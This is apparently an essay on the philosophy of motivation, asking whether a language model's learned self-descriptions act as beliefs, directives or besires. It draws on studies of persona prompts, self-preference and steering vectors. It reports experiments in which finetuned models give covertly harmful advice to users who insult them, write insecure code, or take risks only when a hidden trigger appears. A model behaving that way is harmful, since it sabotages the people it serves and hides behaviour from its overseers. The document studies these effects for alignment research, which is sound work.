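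A better test would give the model a reason to be unlike Qwen. For example, the system prompt could describe the model as a new assistant built to avoid Qwen's known habits. If the model treats the description of Qwen as a belief, it should use it to do the opposite. After training on documents in which Qwen overuses "Thorne", it would use the name less than a model that hadn't read them. A directive that applied only to Qwen would have no effect here, and one that applied to every assistant would still push the model toward "Thorne". Habits like this suit the test better than mistakes about chemistry, since a model has reasons to avoid false statements whatever it believes about Qwen. One reader of the Qwen results suggested using favorite colors and activities for much the same reason. Post-training may have taught the model to suppress statements it recognizes as false or dangerous, which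 would hide any tendency to imitate Qwen's errors.

The researchers had a different worry, that the model might take even the short Qwen prompt as an instruction to do what Qwen would do, rather than as information about who it is. If so, their results show that the model follows instructions, but give little evidence about whether it is a predictor. In terms of direction of fit, however, the model would still be acting on a belief combined with a separate motive, the desire to obey the prompt. It would have learned from the documents only what obeying involves.

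The simplest version of this explanation also doesn't easily explain the result when documents were placed in the conversation. The role-play prompt explicitly asked for Qwen's behavior and the documents described it, yet the model didn't produce it, possibly because safety training makes models resist strange behavior they encounter in a conversation. The researchers call this part of the experiment crude. To address this, they propose training the model to answer without a system prompt as it would have answered with one. The model would then take itself to be Qwen without having an instruction to follow.

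### When the description is about someone else

A defender of the directive could also reply that a model told it is Claude has learned something about Qwen, which isn't a self-description unless the model takes itself to be Qwen. The amnesiac Brad Pitt can know that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication and do nothing about it, but this doesn't show that the belief "I must take my medication" can leave him unmoved. On this view, the Qwen prompt adds the belief "I am Qwen" rather than a desire. That belief turns "Qwen does this" into "I do this", and the new first-person state might have world-to-mind fit by itself. Switching to the Claude prompt then removes the state we wanted to test.

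Some evidence suggests that a single line of text can change what a model treats as itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to pair positive and negative words with the names of two AI systems. GPT-4o, used through an interface that didn't tell it which model it was, favored GPT over Gemini in 53% of its pairings, which is close to chance. That figure rose to 94% when a line in its system prompt identified it as ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2% when the line identified it as Gemini. It paired words such as "me" and "mine" with GPT 98% of the time with the ChatGPT line and 6% of the time with the Gemini line. Qwen models also favored themselves when told their true identity, and a false identity weakened or reversed the preference.

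The line didn't ask for a preference, so simple obedience is a poor explanation of the result. Mentioning the name doesn't explain it either, because "You are not ChatGPT" failed to produce the same preference for GPT. Lehr and colleagues also told the models to be neutral, reasoning that a model playing a role would then play a neutral one, and Gemini's bias didn't change. That is weaker evidence, since a character can be biased while trying to be fair. If "You are Qwen" has a similar effect on Qwen3-32B, then the prompt makes the description first-personal, and the defender is right that switching personas changes two things at once.

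*Slot Machines* (2026), a study of how models keep track of several people or things described in a text, is evidence on the other side. It used probes to find where a model's activations hold each one's traits. When the user or the assistant described themselves, the traits appeared in the same places, and with mostly the same patterns, as when the text described a third party. The researchers found no special role for information about the self in any of the models they tested. This makes it less likely that a description changes its direction of fit just because it is in the first person. But the descriptions were in the conversation, not in training documents, and information stored in the same way can still have different effects, as a shopping list and a detective's record would even if they were in the same notebook.

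The Qwen experiment has a further problem with first-personal descriptions, at least where the documents concern false beliefs. A model that took these documents to be about itself and accepted everything in them would have to think, for example, "I believe that this enzyme works without lipoic acid, but it doesn't". Nobody can sensibly think this about themselves (it is an example of Moore's paradox), although it is easy to think that Qwen believes something false. The model could more easily give up the false belief or keep treating Qwen as someone else. In the published examples it treated Qwen as someone else, and even under the Qwen prompt it wrote about errors in "Alibaba Cloud's Qwen model family" without mentioning itself. The documents about habits don't have this problem, because a model can consistently think that it refuses too many questions about China.

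To answer the defender fully, an experimenter would have to keep the model's identity fixed and remove only the motive. The cases involving dangerous mistakes come close to this, since the model was still Qwen and still accepted the claim about Qwen, but acted on it less. However, a wish to keep the user safe could have outweighed a directive without removing it. The largest dispatcher model is another partial case, because it still said it preferred rules after it had stopped following them. It described itself in the first person, but it may only have kept a habit of saying so.

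### Where the motive could come from

If a belief about the Assistant can lead to action only with a separate desire, we should ask what in a language model could supply that desire. The idea that the model is writing a character explains why the Assistant acts on its own goals, but not why the model keeps writing that character.

Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities. The language model could be like an operating system that runs a simulation, with no aims of its own. In that case the tendency to stay in character would not be a desire. At the other extreme, the model could be an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes, and the motive for staying in character would belong to that agent. In between, a simple mechanism might select whichever persona served some goal learned in post-training, such as keeping users engaged.

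We can use Smith's definition to ask which of these involves a desire. Suppose the model detects that its last answer was out of character for Qwen. If it tends to return to Qwen's manner, and finds new ways of doing so when the old ones fail, it has a disposition much like a desire to act as Qwen. If it continues in the manner of that answer, it is only extending a pattern.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) suggests that the motive can't always be a desire to do what the Assistant does. The researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice, none of which featured an AI. In 100 of the stories, a helpful adviser began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. When chatting as the ordinary Assistant, the finetuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model finetuned on stories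 without any sabotage gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

In another experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The Assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit more often, but a dismissive persona created with a system prompt was more likely to pick up the dismissive characters' habit. As with Qwen, the prompt influenced which of the things the model had learned showed up in its conduct. But here no text had described the Assistant or the dismissive persona as having either habit, so the model had no such description to believe. It could have inferred that helpful people in general talk about bees in this situation, and that the Assistant is like them. Or it may carry habits over between similar characters without forming any belief about the Assistant,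 in which case no such belief is paired with a desire to act as the Assistant does. The researchers think their results may conflict with Marks and colleagues' account, because the characters that influenced the Assistant were all human.

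## Deciding whether one state could fit both ways

Looking for a separate desire makes sense only if belief and desire are separate states. J. E. J. Altham coined the word "besire" in 1986 for a single state that is both, as Edwards (2011) notes in *The Many Faces of Besire Theory*. Someone who judges that taking bribes is wrong seems to hold an opinion, which could be true or false, and also seems to be moved by it. This is hard to explain if beliefs never move anyone by themselves, so moral philosophers had a use for a single state that could be true or false and also motivate.

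Edwards quotes Nick Zangwill's warning that besires are not "gerrymandered mereological sums of two states". A belief and a desire that occur together but could each occur alone don't make a besire. So if training on "the assistant declines harmful requests" produces a besire, the state the model uses to describe the assistant must be the same state that makes it decline those requests.

### Smith's objection

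Smith calls this idea "just plain incoherent" (quoted by Law). Park (2013), in *Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment*, illustrates the objection with a thirsty man who believes that there is water in the refrigerator and also wants there to be. When he opens the door and finds none, his belief tends to vanish but his desire tends to endure. If one state were both the belief and the desire, the same perception would have to make it tend both to vanish and to endure.

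Edwards replies that one thing can have two opposed directions, as when a football team tries to move the ball toward one end of the field and to stop it moving toward the other. This doesn't meet the objection, because both efforts help the team win and neither requires the team to stop existing. A better reply is that Smith's definition only mentions tendencies. One thing can't both vanish and endure, but it can have a tendency to do each, just as a helium balloon tied to a stone has a tendency to rise and a tendency to fall. A Humean will answer that the balloon and the stone are two things, which can be separated by cutting the string. Smith has a second argument along those lines, but most defenders of besires think they can avoid the conflict entirely.

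They say that the two directions of fit belong to different contents. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gives the example of someone who believes that racism is wrong. She wants there to be less racism, not to make it the case that racism is wrong. If she finds a lot of racism in her town, her belief is unaffected and her desire can move her to reduce it, so the discovery doesn't place conflicting demands on a single state.

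Park similarly distinguishes two versions of the theory. On the simple version, a besire that p combines a belief that p with a desire that p. Someone who besires that it is moral to save a drowning child would then want to create that moral fact, which is odd. On the better version, the desire is to act as if p is true, for instance by saving the child or criticizing a good swimmer who only watches. Park thinks that Smith's objection may refute the simple version but not the better one. On the better version, when the thirsty man finds the refrigerator empty, he stops both believing that there is water in it and wanting to act as if there were.

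A self-description is the hard case because this reply isn't available. If p is "the assistant declines harmful requests", the belief represents the assistant as declining them, and the desire is for it to decline them. Park's better version doesn't separate the belief from the desire, since the assistant acts as if it declines harmful requests by declining them. A transcript of the assistant helping with a harmful request is therefore both evidence against the belief and a case where the desire is unmet.

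Law argues that a state with a single content can fit both ways because different norms can apply to it, as in his example of the pixies. That may be a good answer to a normative version of the objection. But Smith's version concerns what the state tends to do, and conflicting norms don't determine that.

### Past lapses and future refusals

One solution is to divide the model's conduct by time, so that past conduct corrects the state and the state shapes future conduct. This works well for a single request. Before the model answers, "I will decline this" can still guide the answer, and nothing has yet shown it to be false. Once the model has helped, the sentence is false and no later effort can make it true. The model therefore never perceives that the sentence is false while it could still act to make it true.

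The conflict returns with the general description, because it covers both past and future requests. Suppose the model learns that the assistant helped in 41 of 50 cases. It could accept this and still hold that it will decline from now on, much as people do when they make New Year's resolutions. But it would then have one content about the past and another about the future, as in the racism example. The evidence also bears on the content about the future, because past lapses are a reason to expect more. Someone who has broken the same resolution ten years running may make it again while privately expecting to fail, in which case her directive and her belief are already separate.

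### A state that gives way slowly

The two tendencies could also work at different speeds. Suppose a model describes itself as declining a share s of harmful requests and actually declines a share c. After each round of requests it sees a count, and then

c (next) = c + a(s − c)

s (next) = s − b(s − c).

Here a is how far the model's conduct moves toward the description, and b is how far the description moves toward the model's conduct. If a is zero, the state is a pure record, and if b is zero, it is a pure directive.

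For an invented example, take a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, and let the model describe itself as declining 90% of the time when it declines 40%. After one round the figures are 85% and 55%, and after two they are 82% and 64%. The quantity as + bc stays the same from round to round, so both figures must end at

(0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 40) / (0.3 + 0.1) = 77.5%.

Changes in conduct have closed 37.5 points of the original 50-point gap. This fraction, three-quarters or a/(a + b), is a natural measure of how far a state works as a directive.

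If something keeps the model's conduct at 40% whatever it tries, the description closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each round and comes within five points of the truth after 22 rounds. Such a state works mostly as a directive from one request to the next, but it gradually weakens if the conduct keeps failing to match it. Many human resolutions work this way without contradiction. Smith's charge of incoherence therefore fails against a state that has each tendency to some degree, even when both concern the same content.

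*A State of Besire* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about hope. Brown hopes for a raise. When his boss tells him he won't get one, he stops believing that he will, but he may still hope that she will change her mind. He stops hoping when he sees his next paycheck. The paper proposes loosening Smith's definition so that a state is belief-like if it tends to give way to contrary evidence, and desire-like if it tends to persist despite it. A single state such as hope can then be both, because it can persist despite strong evidence but give way to conclusive evidence.

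This definition is too loose for judging a model, because it leaves out Smith's point that a desire also disposes someone to bring about what they desire. A stubborn belief, like Fred's that it won't rain, can also survive strong evidence and give way to conclusive evidence. Fred will change his mind when he gets wet, but he hasn't been trying to keep the rain away. A model that keeps its description of its conduct after ten contrary transcripts and gives it up after a hundred may be no different from Fred. We would also need to see its conduct move closer to the description while it still holds it.

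In intermediate cases, the question of whether a model believes something may have no answer. Suikkanen (2024), in *How to Dissolve the Moral Problem*, considers the view that a belief is just a bundle of dispositions. He quotes Gilbert Ryle, for whom believing that the ice is thin includes skating warily as well as telling people that it is thin. If "believe" is vague, someone can have enough of these dispositions to be a borderline case, and there may then be no fact about whether he believes the ice is thin. The same could be true of a model in the middle of the range. We could still measure a and b, and a developer who wants to know what a correction to the description will do needs those two numbers more than a decision about whether to call the model's state a belief.

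### A besire and a belief that makes itself true

A besire is easy to mistake for a belief that merely makes itself true, because a person or model with either will tend to act in line with it. The two differ in what happens after the person or model sees clear contrary evidence. Suppose again that a model describes itself as declining 90% of harmful requests but declines only 40%, and that it now sees an accurate count and accepts it.

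| What training left | Description after the count | Refusals after the count |
|---|---|---|
| A record | Falls to 40% | Stay at 40% |
| A directive | Stays at 90% | Rise |
| A belief that makes itself true | Falls | Fall below 40% |
| A besire | Falls part of the way | Rise |

In the third row, the high description had been helping to produce some of the refusals, so correcting it leads to fewer refusals. Similarly, a jumper whose confidence helps him across a chasm becomes less confident and jumps worse after watching a film of himself falling short, whereas someone with a besire would jump harder. Neither pattern is visible when an accurate description and the conduct it produces settle at a fixed point, as in the earlier example of repeated correction, because there is no gap between them for the model to respond to.

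The third row also covers a belief combined with a desire to act as the assistant does. If the model comes to believe that the assistant usually helps, that desire will lead it to help. But a different desire would produce the pattern in the last row. A model might have a pure record of the assistant's conduct and, from its training on demonstrations, a separate desire to decline harmful requests. The count would correct the record and show the model that its desire was unmet. The model would then describe the assistant as refusing less often, and would itself refuse more often, although no single state caused both changes.

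### Can the two halves come apart?

Smith's second argument is that any apparent besire is a belief and a desire that happen to occur together, and that one could in principle remove either and leave the other. In terms that go back to Hume, Smith (1989) says that believing the world is a certain way is one thing, and "what I desire to do in the light of that belief is quite another".

Park tries to show this by changing something that affects only the desire. Before the thirsty man reaches the refrigerator, he finds a bottle on the table and drinks it. He still believes that there is water in the refrigerator, but no longer wants to open the door. The belief and the desire can also vary in opposite directions. If he has poor eyesight and is very thirsty, he may be unsure whether he saw any water but desperate to look, while if he sees well and isn't thirsty, he may be certain and not care.

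A defender of besires can agree with all of this, since nobody thinks a belief about a refrigerator is a besire. The dispute is about moral judgments, where the evidence is less clear. Zangwill describes two rational people who are equally confident that taking a bribe is wrong, one of whom takes it. He attributes the difference to a separate desire. Park also rejects besires, but thinks this argument fails because a besire could vary separately in confidence and in motivational strength. The person who takes the bribe could hold the besire just as confidently but be less motivated by it, or have a stronger desire for money.

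Sergio Tenenbaum has a bolder defense. He thinks that someone who says saving a drowning child is right, but isn't motivated to do it, hasn't fully grasped what she is saying and so doesn't have the same moral belief. Park asks what else we should call the state of a depressed person who sincerely says this. We can make his question more precise for a language model. Suppose a model keeps describing the assistant as declining certain requests but stops declining them. If it also stops predicting complaints about refusals and can no longer say which requests the assistant would turn down, Tenenbaum's diagnosis is plausible. If it still does both as well as before, it has kept whatever the description contributed to its thinking and lost only the motive.

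Likewise, in the invented model above, a Humean would look for something that changes a, the pull on conduct, without changing the description or b. Changing the system prompt came close to this in the Qwen3 persona study, though only for a description of someone else.

Even successfully separating the motive from the belief wouldn't fully settle whether they had been one state. Chemists can split water into hydrogen and oxygen, but this doesn't show that a glass of water is a glass of two gases. Perhaps an experimenter who removes the motive destroys a besire and leaves a belief in its place. The defender of besires then needs to say what the single state explains that a belief and a desire together would not. Holton thinks this is the real weakness of besires, and that Smith's only remaining argument is Ockham's razor, the advice not to assume more kinds of thing than one needs.

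*A State of Besire* argues that hope is more than a belief and a desire. In its example, Vera and Alex each receive a lottery ticket. Both would like to win, and both think it possible but unlikely. Alex keeps imagining what he would buy and hopes to win, while Vera doesn't hope because she doesn't want to be disappointed. Since they have the same belief and the same desire, hope must involve something more. I find this convincing, but the extra ingredient could be Alex's habit of dwelling on the prize. Hope would then be a combination of three things, not a single state that fits both ways.

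### Representations that describe and direct

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, reverses the argument from simplicity. She proposes that the simplest representations both describe and direct, and that pure beliefs and pure desires came later. Her first example is a hen's food call, which brings the chicks to the food and works properly only when there is food there. The call leads directly to action, so the chicks need not form a belief that there is food, recall that they want to eat, and work out what to do. But a pure belief is useless to an animal until it can combine the belief with a goal, which takes a capacity for inference that the chicks may lack.

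Millikan named these representations after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, and she also finds them in human speech. A parent who says "We don't eat peas with our fingers" is telling the child both what people do and what to do. An officer who says "You will report to the CO at 6 am sharp" gives the soldier an intention to report without his first having to want to. Millikan suspects that people learn social roles in the same way, by thinking about "what teachers do" without distinguishing custom from instruction. "The assistant declines harmful requests" could also be both a description and an instruction.

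In most of these examples, however, what is described differs from what is directed. The hen's call describes where the food is and directs the chicks to come. The remark about peas describes a custom of the family or society and directs one child to follow it, so it isn't made false if that child eats peas by hand. A document about what AI assistants do could work the same way on a model that takes itself to be one of them. If the model lapsed once, it would have failed to follow the custom, but the lapse would have little bearing on whether the custom exists.

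Millikan recognizes that intentions are different, because their directive and descriptive contents are the same. If a woman's brain already represents what she is definitely going to do, making a second copy to plan the rest of her day would be wasteful, since the first can both guide the action and predict it. This is a good reason to expect that a single state could do both jobs. It also gives defenders of besires a reply to Ockham's razor, because a theory with one fewer kind of state may need twice as many representations.

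But Millikan's categories don't match Smith's. She counts a representation as directive if its proper function is to bring about what it represents. Something's proper function is, roughly, the effect that explains why things of its kind have continued to be reproduced. A representation can have that function even if it rarely performs it. A state left by training on documents has a short history and was shaped by success in predicting text. It might acquire a directive function later, if reinforcement learning strengthened it because it led to rewarded refusals. We could know all of this and still not know what the state would do after fifty transcripts of lapses.

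The category may also be too broad to help. Some theories, like Millikan's, explain what a representation means by its function. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if these theories also hold that simple representations both describe and direct, it follows that all representations do. The detective's notebook would then count as a pushmi-pullyu representation, just like the hen's call.

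Her account does bear on the generality test, which checks whether a model uses a claim in other tasks. The hen's call leads directly to action, so a chick can't use the information for anything else. A self-description that passes the test isn't tied to one kind of action in this way, but it may still be a representation like an intention, which a person can use in planning as well as in acting.

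### When one vector changes both report and conduct

Two studies from 2025 looked inside finetuned models for what produces their reports and conduct. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained Google's Gemma 3 12B always to choose the riskier of two options in many invented situations, or always the safer one. The examples didn't say which option was risky. As in earlier experiments of this kind, the model could afterwards say that it liked or avoided risk.

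They used an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed, and confined it to a single layer. They then measured what the adapter added to the model's activations at 40 points, 20 in a training example and 20 in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions almost always lay along the same line. The adapter therefore had much the same effect on the model whatever the text, even when the text had nothing to do with risk.

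An addition of this kind is called a steering vector. If h stands for the activations at that layer, the change is simply

h (new) = h + v,

with the same v each time. Wang and colleagues also trained such vectors directly, without an adapter, and on the risk task these gave self-reports at least as accurate as the adapter's. When they looked for the words most closely associated with the vector from the cautious model, they found "lowering", "cautious" and "reductions", along with "clarinet".

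Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used the smallest possible adapter, which can only add multiples of one fixed vector B. It calculates the multiple by multiplying the incoming activations x by a row of numbers A. On risky choices, this adapter made the model's self-reports accurate every time, as did an adapter with 32 pairs of A and B in every layer. For models trained to write insecure code, self-reports were accurate 85% of the time with the small adapter and 82% with the large one. The small adapter did somewhat worse than the large one on a game in which the model tries to get someone to say a secret word.

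The vectors for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common. Adding the risk vector made a model describe its code correctly in only about 20% of answers, and removing the part of each vector that lay along the other made little difference. These models hadn't acquired a general ability to observe themselves. But Bozoukov and colleagues scored only what the models said, so their results don't show how closely each vector's effect on reports matched its effect on conduct.

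Wang and colleagues found one vector that makes the model both choose risky options and say that it likes risk. This looks more like a discovery of besires, but we would also expect it from a common cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents the concept of risk and uses it for many purposes, so pushing the activations toward it affects all of them. The report and the choices would then both be effects of that push, as the barometer reading and the storm are both effects of low air pressure.

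The vector itself can't be a besire in Smith's sense, because it can't respond to evidence. The experimenter adds the same v whatever the model has just read. If we showed the steered model a tally showing that it had mostly chosen the safe option, v would stay the same, and any revision of the model's report would have to come from elsewhere in the model. Later layers could also use the vector separately for choosing and for describing.

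In one experiment, the model's conduct changed without an accurate report of the change. Wang and colleagues trained the model to take risks only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Both the adapter and a single directly trained vector produced this behavior almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. But the trained models did worse than the original model on questions about the trigger.

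All of these models learned from demonstrations, so the studies mainly explain how a report can come to fit conduct. To look for a besire, researchers would have to train a model on descriptions, extract a vector if there is one, and add it at different strengths. If the report and the conduct always changed in proportion, and no other intervention could change one alone, the case for a single state would be much stronger. Researchers would still have to show the model contrary evidence and see how it responded.

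### Firm expectations and self-confirming predictions

Some writers on AI alignment doubt that there is anything further to find out about whether such a state is a desire or an expectation. The forum post that introduced the handshake robot applies the idea to chat models that refuse to discuss suicide. We could say that the model wants the assistant character to avoid the subject, or that it very strongly expects the character never to discuss it. According to the post, these two explanations are essentially the same.

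They do predict the same refusals as long as nothing contradicts the expectation. But the robot's grip depends on how far it updates its expectation, and a strong expectation is still one that updates. Suppose a model expects the assistant to decline 99% of the time, with a confidence equivalent to having seen 1,000 cases. After 50 new cases with only 9 refusals, it should expect

(990 + 9) / (1,000 + 50) ≈ 95%.

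After 5,000 new cases with refusals at the same rate, the model should expect the assistant to refuse in (990 + 900) / (1,000 + 5,000) = 31.5% of cases. If it acts as it expects the assistant to act, it will then help with most requests. If it instead desired that the assistant decline, these cases would give it no reason to weaken that desire, and it could treat each lapse as an occasion to do better. The post is right that an expectation passes Smith's test for a desire in the extreme case where no evidence can change it and it always brings conduct into line with itself, and it then matters little which word we use.

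In 2026 another writer developed the idea that language models are predictors "all the way down", with no separate goals behind their predictions. On this view, an action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor holds it. For a predictor X and a statement φ, this means that

P(φ | X believes φ) > P(φ).

"I grab that glass of water" is an action because believing it sets the arm in motion, whereas believing "the sun will rise" has no effect on the sun. Believing "I will be hydrated" also makes hydration more likely, but only through drinking, so the full definition limits actions to a smallest set of beliefs through which all the others have their effects. A goal is then an outcome that the predictor expects and that depends on its actions, such as being hydrated. "I will freeze" isn't a goal because the predictor doesn't expect it.

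This gives a clear account of how a model could act without desires in the ordinary sense. A self-description would count as an action, or something close to one, whenever the model's conduct moves toward it. But conduct could move toward a self-description whether it is a directive, a besire or a belief that works through a separate desire, so we can't use the definition to determine which of them we have.

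It is also too broad. A nervous speaker who is sure that he will stumble over his words is more likely to stumble. His belief helps make itself true through his own speech, even though he is trying not to stumble. Smith's test distinguishes this belief from a desire to stumble. If the speaker gets through the first few minutes without a mistake, his belief fades and he goes on speaking fluently. Someone who wanted to stumble, perhaps to win sympathy, would notice that he hadn't yet done so and start stumbling on purpose.

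The self-prediction view is compatible with this distinction. It has to explain long-term goals, such as an Olympic medal that an athlete at first has no reason to expect. The 2026 proposal is that she has a bias toward "I will win a medal" so strong that her other beliefs, about what she will eat and how she will train, adjust to fit it. If she loses a race and responds by training harder, the prediction is functioning as a desire in Smith's sense. If she instead concludes that she won't win and trains less, it was an ordinary prediction that had been helping to make itself true. Even if everything in a language model is a prediction, an experimenter can still test which predictions the model revises when they turn out to be false.
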